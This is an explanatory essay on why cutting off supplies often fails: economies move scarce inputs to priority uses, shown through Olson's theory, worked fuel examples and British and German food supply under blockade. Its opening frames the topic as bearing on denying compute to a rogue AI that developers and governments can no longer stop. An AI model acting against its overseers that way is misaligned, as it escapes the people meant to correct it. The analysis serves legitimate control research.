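# Why cutting off supplies often disappoints: how economies under attack reallocate, and whether a rogue AI could do the same

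## How reallocation blunts the loss of an input

Input denial is the attempt to weaken an adversary by cutting off something it uses. Warships can blockade a coast, bombers can wreck a factory, a government can forbid its firms to sell, and an operator can switch off a facility. Britain and France raided each other's merchant ships during the long eighteenth century. In both world wars, each side tried to keep food, fuel and metals from the other. Since 1945, governments have increasingly used sanctions, which aim at similar economic damage by legal and peaceful means. The United States now restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Input denial is also an obvious option against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and governments and that they can no longer reliably stop. Any such system would need compute, the processing capacity on which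 AI runs, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

Economic warfare has often disappointed the attacker. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, surveyed eight groups of cases from 1688 to the end of apartheid and found immediate success in none of them. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy withheld its cotton in the belief that Britain could not do without it, but Britain had other sources and the embargo failed. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, reckons that at least 80 per cent of what historians think they know about the subject comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945. He and Broadberry chose their wider set of cases partly to correct for that reliance on one country.

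Cutting off supplies often disappoints in large part because economies reallocate, moving what remains of a scarce input from low-priority uses to high-priority ones. If a country loses two-fifths of its fuel, its army need not lose the same share, because other users can go without. The American economist Mançur Olson developed this idea in the early 1960s, in studies of the bombing of Germany and of Britain's wartime food supply.

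### What an adversary can do about a loss

Broadberry and Harrison show that adversaries rarely gave in or suffered the intended damage, the two outcomes attackers have tended to expect. They responded in many other ways. One was reallocation, which, unlike the others, changes only who gets the supply that remains after the attack.

- Running down stocks fills the gap from a store. It protects every use at once, the trivial along with the vital, but only until the store is empty. A country that uses 100 units a month and loses 40 of them can carry on unchanged for two months with 80 units in its tanks.
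- Substitution means meeting the same need with a different input or method. Under blockade in the First World War, German industry made synthetic nitrates to replace the natural ones it had imported, and turned to flax, hemp and wood fibre in place of cotton.
- New sources bring in more of the same input. Rhodesia rerouted its trade to get round United Nations sanctions, South Africa developed a synthetic oil industry, and Cuba found a patron in the Soviet Union.
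- Rebuilding restores capacity that the attacker has destroyed, often in smaller and more scattered plants. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry whose staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, found that raids commonly did much less harm to machines than to the buildings around them, which made recovery easier.
- Military escalation changes the contest itself. The adversary may seize territory that produces the input, or strike before the shortage bites. Japan answered American sanctions on its oil and iron with the attack on Pearl Harbor.

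An adversary that expects the attack can do most of this beforehand, by stockpiling or signing up allies. It can also defend its supply lines with convoys and fighter aircraft, as many did.

In practice an economy responds to a loss in several ways at once, so a historian who finds that arms output held up after a raid cannot credit reallocation without checking how much stockpiles and repairs contributed. Reallocation is worth isolating because it requires only a market or ministry that can move what is left, and low-priority users to take it from. It doesn't depend on stockpiles, inventions or allies. An attacker could therefore estimate much of its effect in advance from figures on how much of each input different users consume.

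### Average and marginal value

A household that loses a tenth of its water supply stops washing the car but still has enough to drink. People give up the least useful things first, so a small loss spares the essential uses that a total loss would end. An encyclopedia article, *Böhm-Bawerk, Eugen Von*, credits the Austrian economist Carl Menger with the principle that, because equal units of a good are interchangeable, losing one unit sacrifices only the least important use the stock was serving. Economists call the value of that use the marginal value.

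Böhm-Bawerk illustrated the idea with numbers in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1888). A man owns five identical goods. One line of employment offers four uses for them, worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, and another offers four more, worth 9, 7, 5 and 3. He chooses the five best uses across both lines, worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Together they bring him 40, an average of 8 for each good. If a thief takes one of the goods, the owner loses only 6, whichever one it was. Even if it served the use worth 10, he can replace it with the good from the use worth 6.

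Olson made the same argument about bombing. A good may have essential uses that the adversary will give up almost anything else to protect, yet losing a little of the supply may do little harm. Harrison (2022), in *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson*, quotes him as writing that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. Olson also held that in an economy with well-connected markets, a dollar's worth of food has about the same strategic value at the margin as a dollar's worth of anything else, because buyers who got more from one than from the other would already have shifted their spending. An attacker who chooses a target because "they cannot fight without it" is thinking about the loss of the whole supply, when the attack will usually remove only a part.

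### A worked example

In an invented example, a country uses 100 units of fuel. Each unit's worth is its value to the government's war aims, though a family that had run out of fuel would rank the uses differently. Arms factories burn 25 units worth 10 each, transport takes 15 worth 5 each, and civilians take 60 worth 1 each. The whole supply is worth 385 (250 for arms, 75 for transport and 60 for civilians), or 3.85 a unit on average.

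An attack removes 40 units. The government takes all 40 from civilians, so the arms factories keep their full supply and the loss in value is 40, about 10 per cent of the total. An attacker who multiplied the 40 units by their average value would have forecast a loss of 154, or 40 per cent. One who used the arms factories' value of 10 per unit would have forecast 400, which is more than the entire supply was worth. Larger cuts would reach progressively more valuable uses.

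| Fuel lost | Left for civilians (of 60) | Left for transport (of 15) | Left for arms (of 25) | Value lost | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 15 | 25 | 40 | about 10% |
| 70% | 0 | 5 | 25 | 110 | about 29% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 185 | about 48% |

Losing each of the first 60 units does the government 1 point of damage, each of the next 15 does 5, and each one after that does 10. Raising the cut from 70 to 80 per cent therefore adds 75 points, nearly twice the damage from losing the first 40 units.

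The cushion is the share of an input that goes to nonessential uses, so the adversary can lose that much before any essential use suffers. In this country it is 75 per cent if only arms production counts as essential, and 60 per cent if transport does too. The second figure is more realistic because arms factories need transport. The model treats the three uses as independent, so its bottom row shows arms factories running at four-fifths of their old rate with no transport, which would be impossible in a real economy. The model also assumes that someone can redirect the input to essential uses. Where markets are poorly connected and the ration office is weak, fuel will keep heating empty rooms while a factory that needs it stands idle.

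German nitrogen in 1944 is close to a real example. Nitrogen was needed for both fertiliser and explosives, and agriculture received 54 per cent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Allied raids on Germany's synthetic oil plants, which also made most of its nitrogen, then cut monthly output by 73 per cent, from about 75,000 tons early in 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. The authorities first planned to reduce agriculture's share to 25 per cent for the next crop and later cancelled it altogether, which kept the munitions plants supplied for a time. But the loss was larger than agriculture's entire share. By the end of 1944 what the Survey called the "cushion" of nitrogen that could be diverted from farming was nearly gone, explosives output had fallen with the nitrogen supply, and munitions workers were filling out shells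 with rock salt.

A few weeks before Germany's surrender, Albert Speer, the minister for war production, gave nitrogen back to the farms, leaving less for ammunition. He told his interrogators that he had judged the war lost and wanted to protect the next year's crop. Which uses get an input first depends on what the people in charge are trying to achieve, so when their aim changes, the input can go back to uses that had ranked lower.

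### Fixed proportions and substitution

The forecast of a 40 per cent loss comes from a fixed-proportions model, in which each product needs inputs in set ratios, so losing 40 per cent of one input cuts output by 40 per cent. Olson objected to using such models to choose bombing targets. In Harrison's wording of the objection, they predict crippling damage from the loss of a single commodity only because they assume from the start that substitution is impossible.

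In the fuel example, no arms factory can make a shell with less fuel than before. Arms output still survives the 40 per cent cut because the government reallocates fuel among the country's activities. The attacker's forecast would come true only if both the amount of the input each product needs and the division of the input among products were fixed. Engineers can vouch for the first condition but know very little about the second, so an attacker who consults only engineers will tend to overestimate how much the target matters.

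If producers can also change their mix of inputs, the loss shrinks further. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no replacement is possible and rises as replacement gets easier. Suppose the arms factories could run 10 of their 25 units' worth of work on coal, at an extra cost of 2 a unit. After an 80 per cent cut, they would burn 15 units of fuel and use coal for the rest, leaving 5 units of fuel for transport. Arms output would not fall, and the total loss would be 130 (60 from civilians, 50 from transport and 20 for the coal) instead of 185. But the coal, miners and railway wagons have to come from somewhere, so easy substitution in one factory can cause a new shortage in another.

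### Losses in rounds

Denial campaigns last for years, and Broadberry and Harrison build on Olson to describe what happens over several rounds. In the first, the economy loses some of its supply of a commodity and makes up the loss by economising, finding substitutes, drawing on inventories and cutting inessential uses. Essential uses lose little or nothing. But these measures leave the economy with smaller reserves, fewer easy savings left to make and a higher marginal cost for all goods as it enters the second round. If the attack goes on, the economy can keep adjusting only for as long as households will work harder and consume less.

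For example, suppose the attacker removes 20 units of fuel at a time from the fuel country. Each of the first three blows causes a loss of 20 and leaves arms production unchanged. The fourth causes a loss of 125, because it wipes out transport and reaches the arms factories. A commander who reviewed the campaign after the third blow would have good evidence that it was achieving nothing, even though the next blow would cut arms production.

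The simple arithmetic understates the harm to the country under attack in one respect, because it values each unit of fuel taken from civilians at 1 however many the government has already taken. But civilians are also the workforce, and Harrison stresses that a war effort depends in the long run on the same people who absorb its shortages. Taking the tenth unit from them causes more sickness and lost output than taking the first, either immediately or within a year or two.

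Governments can put off that reckoning because the people making the decisions seldom go without. Broadberry and Harrison use the term "displacement effect" for the way a regime shifts the burden onto people outside its circle of power. The limit to this is partly physical (hunger, exhaustion) and partly a matter of morale and politics, and nobody knows in advance where it lies. They borrow Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, then suddenly," to describe how that limit is reached.

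Planners who forget that an economy can adapt expect it to collapse within weeks. When it doesn't, their critics conclude that the attack did no harm. Broadberry and Harrison judge that this disillusionment is also overdone, because adapting has been draining the adversary's resources all along.

The leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan seem to have missed a consequence of this in the 1930s. Expecting a blockade, they cut their dependence on imports in advance. They eliminated imports that were inessential or easy to replace at home, which left those they could not replace, such as oil and high-grade iron ore. They looked safer because total trade fell, but each remaining shipload became more valuable. The fuel country would do the same if it weaned its civilians off all 60 of their units before the war. It would then need only 40 units, but it would have no civilian use left to cut, so the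 first unit it lost would be worth 5 instead of 1.

The first round of this account is well documented, but the last is much harder to establish. In every collapse that Broadberry and Harrison (2026) studied in *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, from France in 1814 to Japan in 1945, the effects of economic attack were mixed with those of military defeat. They do not think denial could have caused any of these collapses by itself. They say success requires both time and complementary force, which is military or other pressure applied alongside denial that closes off the adversary's other options, such as finding a new supplier or widening the war.

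### What counts as underperforming

Harrison counts an attack as a tactical success when it sinks the ships or destroys the factories, but as a strategic success only if the enemy's fighting power falls as a result. Input denial underperforms when it does less damage than the attacker expected to the protected effort, meaning whatever the adversary ranks highest. In the fuel example, where arms ranked highest, a 40 per cent cut did no harm to arms output but reduced the value the country got from its fuel by 10 per cent. Input denial can therefore underperform and still do a great deal of damage, mostly to people the attacker had no particular wish to hurt.

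British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 largely undamaged ones, month by month from April 1943 to June 1944. Harrison reports that total output in the bombed towns fell short of the other group's by 13.7 per cent, but war production by only 6 per cent, and that this second loss shrank as the Germans gained experience in diverting the damage to civilian industry. The 6 per cent may itself overstate the national loss. If managers moved military orders from a bombed town to a spared one, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in the first town and a gain in the second, although Germany as a whole lost nothing.

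### Three quantities to look for

Whether reallocation blunts an attack depends first on how much of the input goes to uses the economy can do without, compared with how much the attacker cuts off. Rich economies can usually give up more, because they put even their most important goods to many trivial uses. Harrison notes that Olson expected supply denial to fail mainly against wealthy economies and where the attacker interrupted only part of the supply, and that he rejected the conclusion that economic warfare was pointless.

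Once the cushion has run out, how much further an adversary can go depends on how easily it can replace the missing input, which varies a great deal between inputs. Wood fibre can replace cotton for some uses, but it cannot replace aviation fuel.

Time is the third quantity, and it does not reliably favour either side. A longer campaign drains stocks and wears civilians down, but it also gives engineers the months they need to redesign a product or rebuild a plant. The attacker's pace matters too. In the First World War, by Harrison's count, Germany took 33 of the war's 52 months to sink the first half of the Allied and neutral shipping it would eventually destroy. When an input disappears that slowly, the other side has years to learn to do without it. If the same cut came in a single week, the other side would have only its stocks and whatever it could immediately take from low-priority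 users.

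## Food in Britain and Germany under blockade

An army can go short of copper for a season, but its soldiers and the people who make its shells have to eat every day, so food seems the hardest input for an economy under attack to do without. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), Olson asked why Britain came through the Napoleonic War and both world wars without a famine, even though it depended on foreign trade more than any other country. German naval commanders twice wrongly expected submarines to starve the British into defeat. The Germans did go hungry in the First World War, although their own farms had supplied most of their food.

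### Olson on food and self-sufficiency

Olson answered by applying his distinction between goods and their uses to food. In a rich country, much of the food supply goes to uses other than keeping people alive. Brewers turn barley into beer, and millers discard part of each grain of wheat to make white bread. Pigs eat grain that people could eat and return only a fraction of its calories as bacon. A government can cut back all of these uses and still leave everyone enough to eat, so food has a cushion, as fuel does. Most of that cushion comes from how the country produces its calories, and little from people eating too much.

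When submarines sink a blockaded country's cargoes of wheat, maize, sugar or oranges, other foods can replace most of them. The government needs the remaining food, put to its best use, to provide enough calories and protein. Weir, in *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production*, quotes the economic historian Alan Milward for the opposing view. Milward held that most economic theorists of war treat food as strategically unique, because planners who are short of steel or coal can use some more plentiful material, but people must eat, and soldiers must eat better than everyone else. This is true of food as a whole, but not of most individual foods.

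Olson also criticized the usual preparation for a blockade, which is to grow more food at home in peacetime. In a VoxEU column, Harrison notes that the threat of war has prompted calls for a larger farm sector for two centuries. Olson's reasoning implies that such efforts are unnecessary and may even do harm, which Harrison thinks most governments would still refuse to discuss. A tariff on grain makes food more expensive and keeps land and workers in farming that would earn more elsewhere. This makes the country poorer, so it has fewer inessential uses of resources to give up in a blockade. A country that has already ploughed its grassland also cannot turn to it for extra crops when imports stop.

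The Napoleonic War is the weakest of Olson's three cases as evidence for reallocation. Engelsberg Ideas' *How to wage economic warfare* recounts how Britain crushed a Franco-Spanish fleet at Trafalgar shortly before 1806. Napoleon could not stop British ships at sea, so he closed the ports of Europe to British trade. But Britain still grew most of its own grain, and around 1810, after poor British harvests, Napoleon licensed the sale of French grain to Britain because he wanted the money. Those sales helped Britain avoid famine.

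### Britain against the submarines, 1914 to 1918

The First World War comes much closer to an experiment, because the two sides differed sharply in how much they depended on imported food. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) traces the difference to trade policy. Britain had opened its market to foreign grain in the 1840s, and from the 1870s cheap American wheat pushed its farmers out of cereals. Germany protected its farmers with tariffs that reached about 40 per cent on cereals by the eve of the war. Between 1885 and 1913 the German wheat harvest grew by about 60 per cent while Britain's shrank by 28 per cent. In 1914 Britain grew about 35 per cent of the calories it needed and Germany about 80 per cent, and most of Germany's imports could arrive overland. Those figures would lead one to expect starvation in Britain rather than in Germany.

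For the first two and a half years of the war, Germany limited its submarine attacks because it had too few submarines and feared bringing the United States into the war. It sank merchant ships without warning for a few months in 1915, but agreed to stop after torpedoing the liner *Lusitania*, which had many Americans on board. In February 1917 it resumed unrestricted attacks. The navy expected to destroy up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month and drive Britain out of the war within six months. Allied and neutral losses reached 881,000 tons in April 1917, but by September they had dropped below 300,000 tons a month, and they stayed near that level until the armistice.

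Olson attributed much of the campaign's failure to the "unexpected flexibility of the British economic system". He used the word substitution broadly enough to include reallocation, and his list of British measures goes further, including some that simply kept ships afloat. Lloyd George, the prime minister, pushed a sceptical Admiralty into trying convoys. Between May 1917 and November 1918, 16,693 ships sailed in convoys, and submarines torpedoed only 102 of them while in convoy. From May 1918 the Allies and neutrals gained more shipping each month than they lost, thanks mainly to American yards.

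Other measures let each ship carry more in a year. Britain bought more from nearer suppliers, so a ship could cross the Atlantic several times in the months it would have spent fetching Australian wheat. North America's share of British imports by value rose from 25 per cent in 1914 to 49 per cent in 1918. The government also sent soldiers in Transport Workers' Battalions to unload ships faster, and the average number working in the ports each day rose from 2,131 in January 1917 to 5,760 in July.

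The British government reallocated shipping space by deciding what the remaining ships should carry. Timber, iron and steel for new buildings took up a great deal of space, and a country can put off building for years by wearing out the houses and factories it already has. Net investment, which had averaged £77 million a year before the war at 1900 prices, fell to minus £28 million in 1916. The general demands of the war must explain much of this fall, since it came before the unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917, but it still freed shipping space. Britain also made fewer goods for export, which freed the space that their imported raw materials had occupied.

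In February 1917 the War Cabinet approved a programme to keep out inessential imports, with the aim of cutting imports by 500,000 tons a month. Total imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, a drop of 16 per cent, or about 583,000 tons a month. Submarines sank many ships but never came close to halving Britain's imports, so the war does not show how the country would have managed on half.

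The government also took over most of the food trade, eventually buying and selling 85 per cent of what people ate. A Wheat Commission made millers turn more of each grain into flour, restricted brewing and subsidised bread. Rationing played a smaller part than its fame suggests. The government first asked people to limit what they ate, approved a rationing scheme for sugar in June 1917, and introduced national rationing only in July 1918, more than a year after the worst month of sinkings.

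Farmers meanwhile ploughed up pasture, because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grass grazed by cattle. The Corn Production Act of 1917 guaranteed them minimum prices to protect them against losses. Between 1913 and 1918 the wheat harvest rose by 58 per cent and the potato harvest by 39 per cent, while beef output fell by a quarter and pork output by 71 per cent. The old pastures also yielded well because they had built up fertility over years of rest. By leaving this land under grass, free trade had in effect given Britain a reserve of fertile soil. No pre-war planner had intended this, but it supports Olson's point about self-sufficiency.

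The British diet changed a great deal during the war, but people consumed almost as many calories as before. Broadberry and Vonyó report that consumption per "man", a unit that adjusts for the smaller needs of women and children, averaged 3,442 calories a day before the war and 3,320 in 1917, the worst year. Butcher's meat supplied 45 per cent fewer calories in 1918 than before the war and butter 46 per cent fewer, but flour, potatoes and margarine made up most of the difference. These substitutions kept consumption above the official requirement of 3,300 calories, which was only about 4 per cent below the pre-war average.

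### Why Germany went hungry

Official German rations fell to 1,344 calories per person a day by autumn 1916 and to as little as 1,100 by the following summer, which drove people to the black market. In the last months of 1918, the meat ration was about an eighth of peacetime consumption. The death rate among German women, which excludes most of the direct effect of the fighting, rose from 14.3 per thousand in 1913 to 17.6 in 1917, while the rate among women in England and Wales fell from 12.2 to 11.4. Both rates jumped in 1918, when influenza struck, so 1917 is the better year to compare.

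Many Germans blamed the British blockade, and so have many historians. Broadberry and Vonyó tested the historian Gerd Hardach's conjecture that the war's excessive demands on the economy did more damage than the blockade. They multiplied the share of food that Germany grew before the war by the wartime fall in farm output, and the share it imported by the wartime fall in imports.

| Source of food | Share before the war | Fall during the war | Loss, as share of pre-war consumption | Share of total loss |
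|---|---|---|---|---|
| German farms | 80% | 40% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Imports | 20% | 61% | 12.2% | 27.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.2% | 100% |

The blockade therefore explains at most about a quarter of the fall in food consumption. Broadberry and Vonyó give a range of 17.5 to 27.6 per cent. The table assumes that food imports fell as fast as imports in general, and it uses an index of total farm output as a proxy for calories, but they note that Harrison reached the same conclusion from figures on the energy content of food. Grain statistics also support this conclusion. Between 1916 and 1917, monthly imports of rye and wheat fell by about 17,000 tons, while monthly German production fell by 282,000 tons.

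The calculation can still understate the blockade's effect because it counts only the food that Germany used to import and then lost. A country whose harvest fails would normally import more, as Britain did when it turned to North America, but the blockade largely prevented Germany from doing so. Germany would also have struggled to pay for extra imports, because its exports fell by 80 per cent and its currency lost value as the government printed money. The calculation also attributes the whole fall in harvests to causes inside Germany, although one of those causes, the shortage of fertiliser, resulted partly from the loss of imported nitrates.

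Even so, no plausible correction makes the loss of imports the main cause. The historian Nicholas Lambert has argued that Britain could have ended the war quickly by carrying out Admiral Fisher's pre-war plan to collapse the international trading system at once through British control of shipping, telegraph cables and finance. Broadberry and Vonyó reply that the plan would have hurt Britain itself and alienated the United States, and that Lambert underestimates how well Germany could adapt. The figures in the table suggest another problem, because even if every food import had stopped on the first day, Germany would have lost only the 20 per cent of its food that came from abroad, less than half of what it had lost by 1918.

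#### An essential use that ranked low

German farm output fell by 11 per cent in the first year of the war and was down 40 per cent by 1917. The army took the farms' men and horses, and munitions plants took nitrates, including synthetic ones, that would have fertilised the fields. From 1916 the Hindenburg Programme, a plan for a huge increase in munitions, took still more. It overloaded the railways so badly that they could not deliver enough coal in the winter of 1916–17.

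A government that reallocates resources has to judge how much each use matters, and the German authorities misjudged farming. They treated it as a source of resources for the war, although the war depended on people whom the farms fed. The mistake was easy to make because the harm came later. A ploughman who joins the army becomes a soldier within weeks, but people don't miss his harvest until the following year, in a city far from his field. Broadberry and Vonyó observe that Germans could easily see how a blockade led to a food shortage, but found it harder to see how mobilisation led to hunger.

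Reallocation in response to the blockade caused only some of this damage, since the army would have wanted men and horses even if every port had stayed open. Nitrates are a clearer example of such reallocation, because the blockade made them scarce and the government then gave shells priority over fertiliser. That turned a shortage of one input into a shortage of another that mattered at least as much. An outside observer who counted agriculture's nitrates as spare supply would have overestimated how much Germany could lose without serious harm.

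Regulation made Germany's food shortages worse. When the authorities capped the price of one product, farmers switched to others that had no cap, and the capped food became scarcer. The government responded with more controls, and by 1916 there was a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. Factories were making arms instead of household goods, so farmers had little to buy with their earnings, and many grew less for the market or sold what they could illegally. Britain had relied more on prices, and its guarantees gave farmers a reason to grow what the government wanted.

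In December 1914, a German commission of academics and officials advised that pigs were competing with people for grain, and by mid-April 1915 Germans had killed 9 million of them. This saved grain, and British pork production later fell by more than two-thirds for much the same reason. But the pigs had also produced manure, so killing them reduced Germany's supply of fertiliser shortly before it ran short.

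### What each country learned

Britain had good reason after 1918 to keep its farmers growing grain, but the government repealed its price guarantees to them in 1921, when wheat prices collapsed and the guarantees were likely to cost £30 million a year. Farmers called the repeal the "Great Betrayal". Britain went back to buying cheap food abroad.

Germany drew the opposite lesson from the same war. Its leaders believed that blockade had starved the country, so in the 1930s they paid 20 to 40 per cent above world prices for essential raw materials and farm staples from countries they hoped to dominate. If Broadberry and Vonyó are right, protecting farms from the army's demands would have done more to feed Germany in 1917 than closing the gap in imports.

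### Britain again, 1939 to 1945

Britain therefore entered the Second World War about as exposed as before. According to Weir, it imported two-thirds of its calories. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) puts the imported share of wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar at more than three-quarters. The loss was far larger than in 1917. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months. Yet calories per person stayed essentially constant throughout, and after a dip at the end of 1939 food stocks never fell below their pre-war level.

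The government began with the same change in farming as in the First World War, but took it much further. Weir's figures show how much farmland and livestock had changed by 1943.

| | 1939 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Land under crops (million acres) | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Permanent grassland (million acres) | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Pigs (millions) | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Poultry (millions) | 64 | 35 |
| Cattle (millions) | 8.1 | 8.4 |
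| Wheat harvest (million tons) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Potato harvest (million tons) | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Wheat imports (million tons) | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Maize and animal feed imports (million tons) | 4.0 | 0.1 |

As the last two rows show, Britain gave up nearly all its imports of maize and animal feed, about 3.9 million tons, but only about 2 million tons of wheat. The loss first affected pigs and hens, which depended on feed. Farmers kept their cattle because a dairy cow yields more calories and protein for its feed than an animal raised for meat. People drank much more milk. Britain kept importing meat, in slightly larger amounts than before, because meat takes up far less shipping space than the feed needed to produce it.

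In the 1943–44 season, British farms produced 55 per cent more calories than before the war. Excluding calories that depended on imported feed and seed, the increase was 91 per cent. Harrison and Voth cite Olson's estimate that the new pattern of farming and eating saved 50 million tons of shipping over the war, nearly two years' worth of Britain's peacetime imports other than oil.

The resulting diet was adequate but dull. People ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar, fruit and poultry. Rationing covered scarcer foods and probably evened out consumption between rich and poor. The government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, which is a good sign that everyone could get enough calories. Adult death rates rose in 1939 and 1940, then fell below the pre-war level by 1942 and kept falling. Dysentery and tuberculosis remained more common than before the war, but neither became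 a serious threat.

Civilians gave up much more of other goods than of food, as clothing, fuel, travel and household durables all became scarce. Weir describes how officials scrutinised every licence to use timber after imports had fallen from 9.5 million tons a year to 1.75 million in 1943. They reduced the varieties of fish box to three or four, and even had coffins made thinner and the heels on women's shoes made shorter. By giving up goods like these, the British could keep eating almost as well as before while half the food ships disappeared. In Olson's terms, timber and food competed for the same ships, and the government could move space from one to the other.

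### The navy and the Americans

None of this would have been enough without ships. If British farms supplied a third of the country's calories before the war and then raised their output by 55 per cent, they still supplied only about half. Redistributing food within Britain could not have provided the rest, which had to come across the Atlantic.

Many ships and lives were lost keeping that route open. *War effort statistics*, a summary of a wartime White Paper, records that Britain had 17.5 million gross tons of ocean-going merchant ships in 1939 and lost 12.5 million by the end of 1943. New building, purchases, captures and American loans brought the fleet back to 15.5 million. Harrison and Voth report that over the whole war, the main Allied and neutral fleets lost 21.5 million tons to enemy action, and more than 30,000 merchant seamen died. Convoys again gave the best protection. Doubling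 a convoy's diameter roughly doubles the number of escorts needed around its edge but makes room for four times as many ships. From 1943, American yards alone were building ships faster than the enemy could sink them.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Germany began the war with 56 operational submarines, barely more than a third of the number it had in 1918. It had spent heavily on surface ships, and each battleship cost as much as 40 submarines. Harrison and Voth conclude that Germany lacked the time to starve Britain and that its leaders lacked the patience. Britain's survival is therefore good evidence that a rich country can absorb the loss of half its food imports, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if a blockade had closed the Atlantic.

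Besides helping with shipping, the United States sent Britain supplies under Lend-Lease, its programme of wartime aid, and Britain did not have to find foreign currency to pay for them. The size of the fall in Britain's imports also depends on the measure used. *The United Kingdom's disappearing wartime imports 1939–45* (Edgerton, 2023) found that one little-known official measure puts imports of goods towards the end of the war at more than twice the best-known figure. Because that figure comes from the national accounts, the finding does not overturn the shipping tonnages for food, but it weakens the picture of wartime Britain as a country that learned to live on its own resources.

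### Did the lost imports cost Britain weapons?

Britain fed its civilians to sustain the war effort, but it might have done so at the expense of its armed forces. Weir tried to estimate how much military output Britain lost because imports fell. Dry-cargo imports (everything except oil and other liquids) fell from 41.9 million tons in 1940 to 22.9 million in 1942, and those meant for industry fell by almost half.

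Weir broke these totals into five groups (two kinds of metals, other industrial materials, staple crops and other foods) and followed individual commodities within each. For each commodity, Weir compared imports with home production, stocks, exports and, where the figures exist, what industry used. If consumption held up while imports fell, the loss of tonnage had done little direct harm.

Britain's supply of the most important materials did hold up. Imports of iron ore fell by 63 per cent between 1939 and 1943, but British mines produced more ore, and Britain imported more finished steel and exported less. The amount of finished steel available rose from 12.6 million tons to at least 13.7 million. Imports of finished aluminium, the main material in aircraft, more than doubled between 1939 and 1942, while imports of its ore, bauxite, fell from 302,000 to 48,000 tons. Importing refined metal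 instead of ore saved scarce shipping space, because ore contains waste rock. Britain could do this only because its allies had the mines, smelters and furnaces to produce the metal.

Weir then estimated how much labour the adjustments took. Replacing industrial imports required fewer than 100,000 extra loggers and other workers, about half of one per cent of the civilian workforce. Farming employed 19 per cent more people in 1943 than in 1939, but many were inexperienced, and one estimate that allows for skill puts the effective increase at 8 per cent. Including the tractors and other machines that farms needed, the whole adjustment took roughly one per cent of civilian labour. Harrison says that the real loss from losing a supply is the resources used to adapt, which are usually worth less than everything that depended on the supply. Weir's one per cent is the closest available measure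 of that loss for Britain.

Weir judges that lost imports reduced British military output by at most "a few percentage points". This is an upper limit inferred from the commodity figures, not a calculated result, and Weir says the true loss cannot be quantified precisely. The estimate also omits some large diversions of military resources, since yards that built merchant ships could have built warships and convoy escorts could have fought elsewhere. Crowded ports and a lack of cargoes may also have reduced imports, in which case submarines caused only part of this small loss.

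Weir also argues that civilians could not absorb the whole shock and leave the war effort unharmed, because Britain had mobilised so thoroughly that they had no surplus left to give up. Anything that made the economy less productive was therefore likely to reduce weapons production. But imports limited production less than factory capacity did in 1940 and 1941, and less than labour did from the end of 1942, so losing a ton of imports did less harm than its weight would suggest.

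### Why poorer and divided economies fared worse

Other countries grew nearly all their own food when they entered the Second World War, but they still struggled to feed themselves, and some failed. Harrison and Voth give two reasons, both of which applied in several countries: poverty, which left few inessential uses of food to give up, and economies so badly integrated that food could not move to where people needed it most.

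An invented example shows how wealth can protect a country from food shortages. Suppose a rich country grows crops worth 6,000 calories per person a day. People eat 2,000 and feed 4,000 to animals, which return a fifth as meat and milk, for a total diet of 2,800 calories. A poor country grows 2,600 calories per person a day. Its people eat 2,400 and feed 200 to animals, for a total diet of 2,440. Now suppose each country loses 30 per cent of its crops.

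The rich country has 4,200 calories left. If people eat 2,450 directly and feed 1,750 to animals, the diet still comes to 2,800, with less meat and more bread. The poor country has 1,820 calories left, so its people lose a quarter of their diet even if they feed nothing to animals. Both countries lost the same share of their supply. The result would be the same whether the lost food had been grown at home or imported, so the poor country would have starved even if it had been fully self-sufficient.

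The rich country does well only if somebody moves grain from animals to people. A farmer will give up his grain if its price rises relative to pork, or if an official can find it and has the authority to take it. If the government caps the price of grain but not of pork, he will keep feeding the grain to his pigs. If the railways are busy carrying shells, his grain may never reach a city even if he wants to sell it.

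Germany in the First World War was rich by the standards of the time, but its food did not move freely to the people who needed it. Broadberry and Vonyó cite a study by Matthias Blum, who used the body measurements of Second World War conscripts to look for malnutrition in the generation born during the First. He found signs of it in every social class. Farmers and the urban poor suffered more than most, and the damage was especially marked on the northern coast and along the Rhine, where people had relied most on buying food from elsewhere.

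## German arms production under bombing, 1942 to 1944

The American airmen who joined the war against Germany in 1942 planned a more selective attack than a naval blockade, which reduces all of a country's seaborne imports. They believed that their bombers could hit individual factories in daylight, and that destroying a few well-chosen ones would halt the rest of the arms industry. Their raids tested whether an economy can do without one supposedly vital part. The British had already given up on such raids because they had lost too many bombers by day and could find nothing smaller than a town at night. From early 1942 they bombed whole industrial towns instead, which tested how an economy copes with damage to every kind of production at once.

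### Choosing targets from a table of industries

Harrison and Voth trace the American approach to Wassily Leontief, an economist at the Office of Strategic Services, an American wartime intelligence agency. Between the wars he had developed input-output analysis, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing a purchase by the buyer's output gives a coefficient, the amount of that input used per unit of output.

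An analyst can use these coefficients to add up needs that no factory manager would see. Suppose making $100 of tanks takes $2 of bearings and $10 of machine tools, and making $100 of machine tools takes $5 of bearings. The tanks then require $2.50 of bearings in total, $2 used directly and 50 cents used to make the machine tools. With a full table, the analyst can follow such chains through every industry in the country.

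The table only describes past purchases. It becomes a forecast of bomb damage when the analyst assumes that the coefficients cannot change. Output then depends on whichever input is scarcest:

output = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ its coefficient), taken over all inputs

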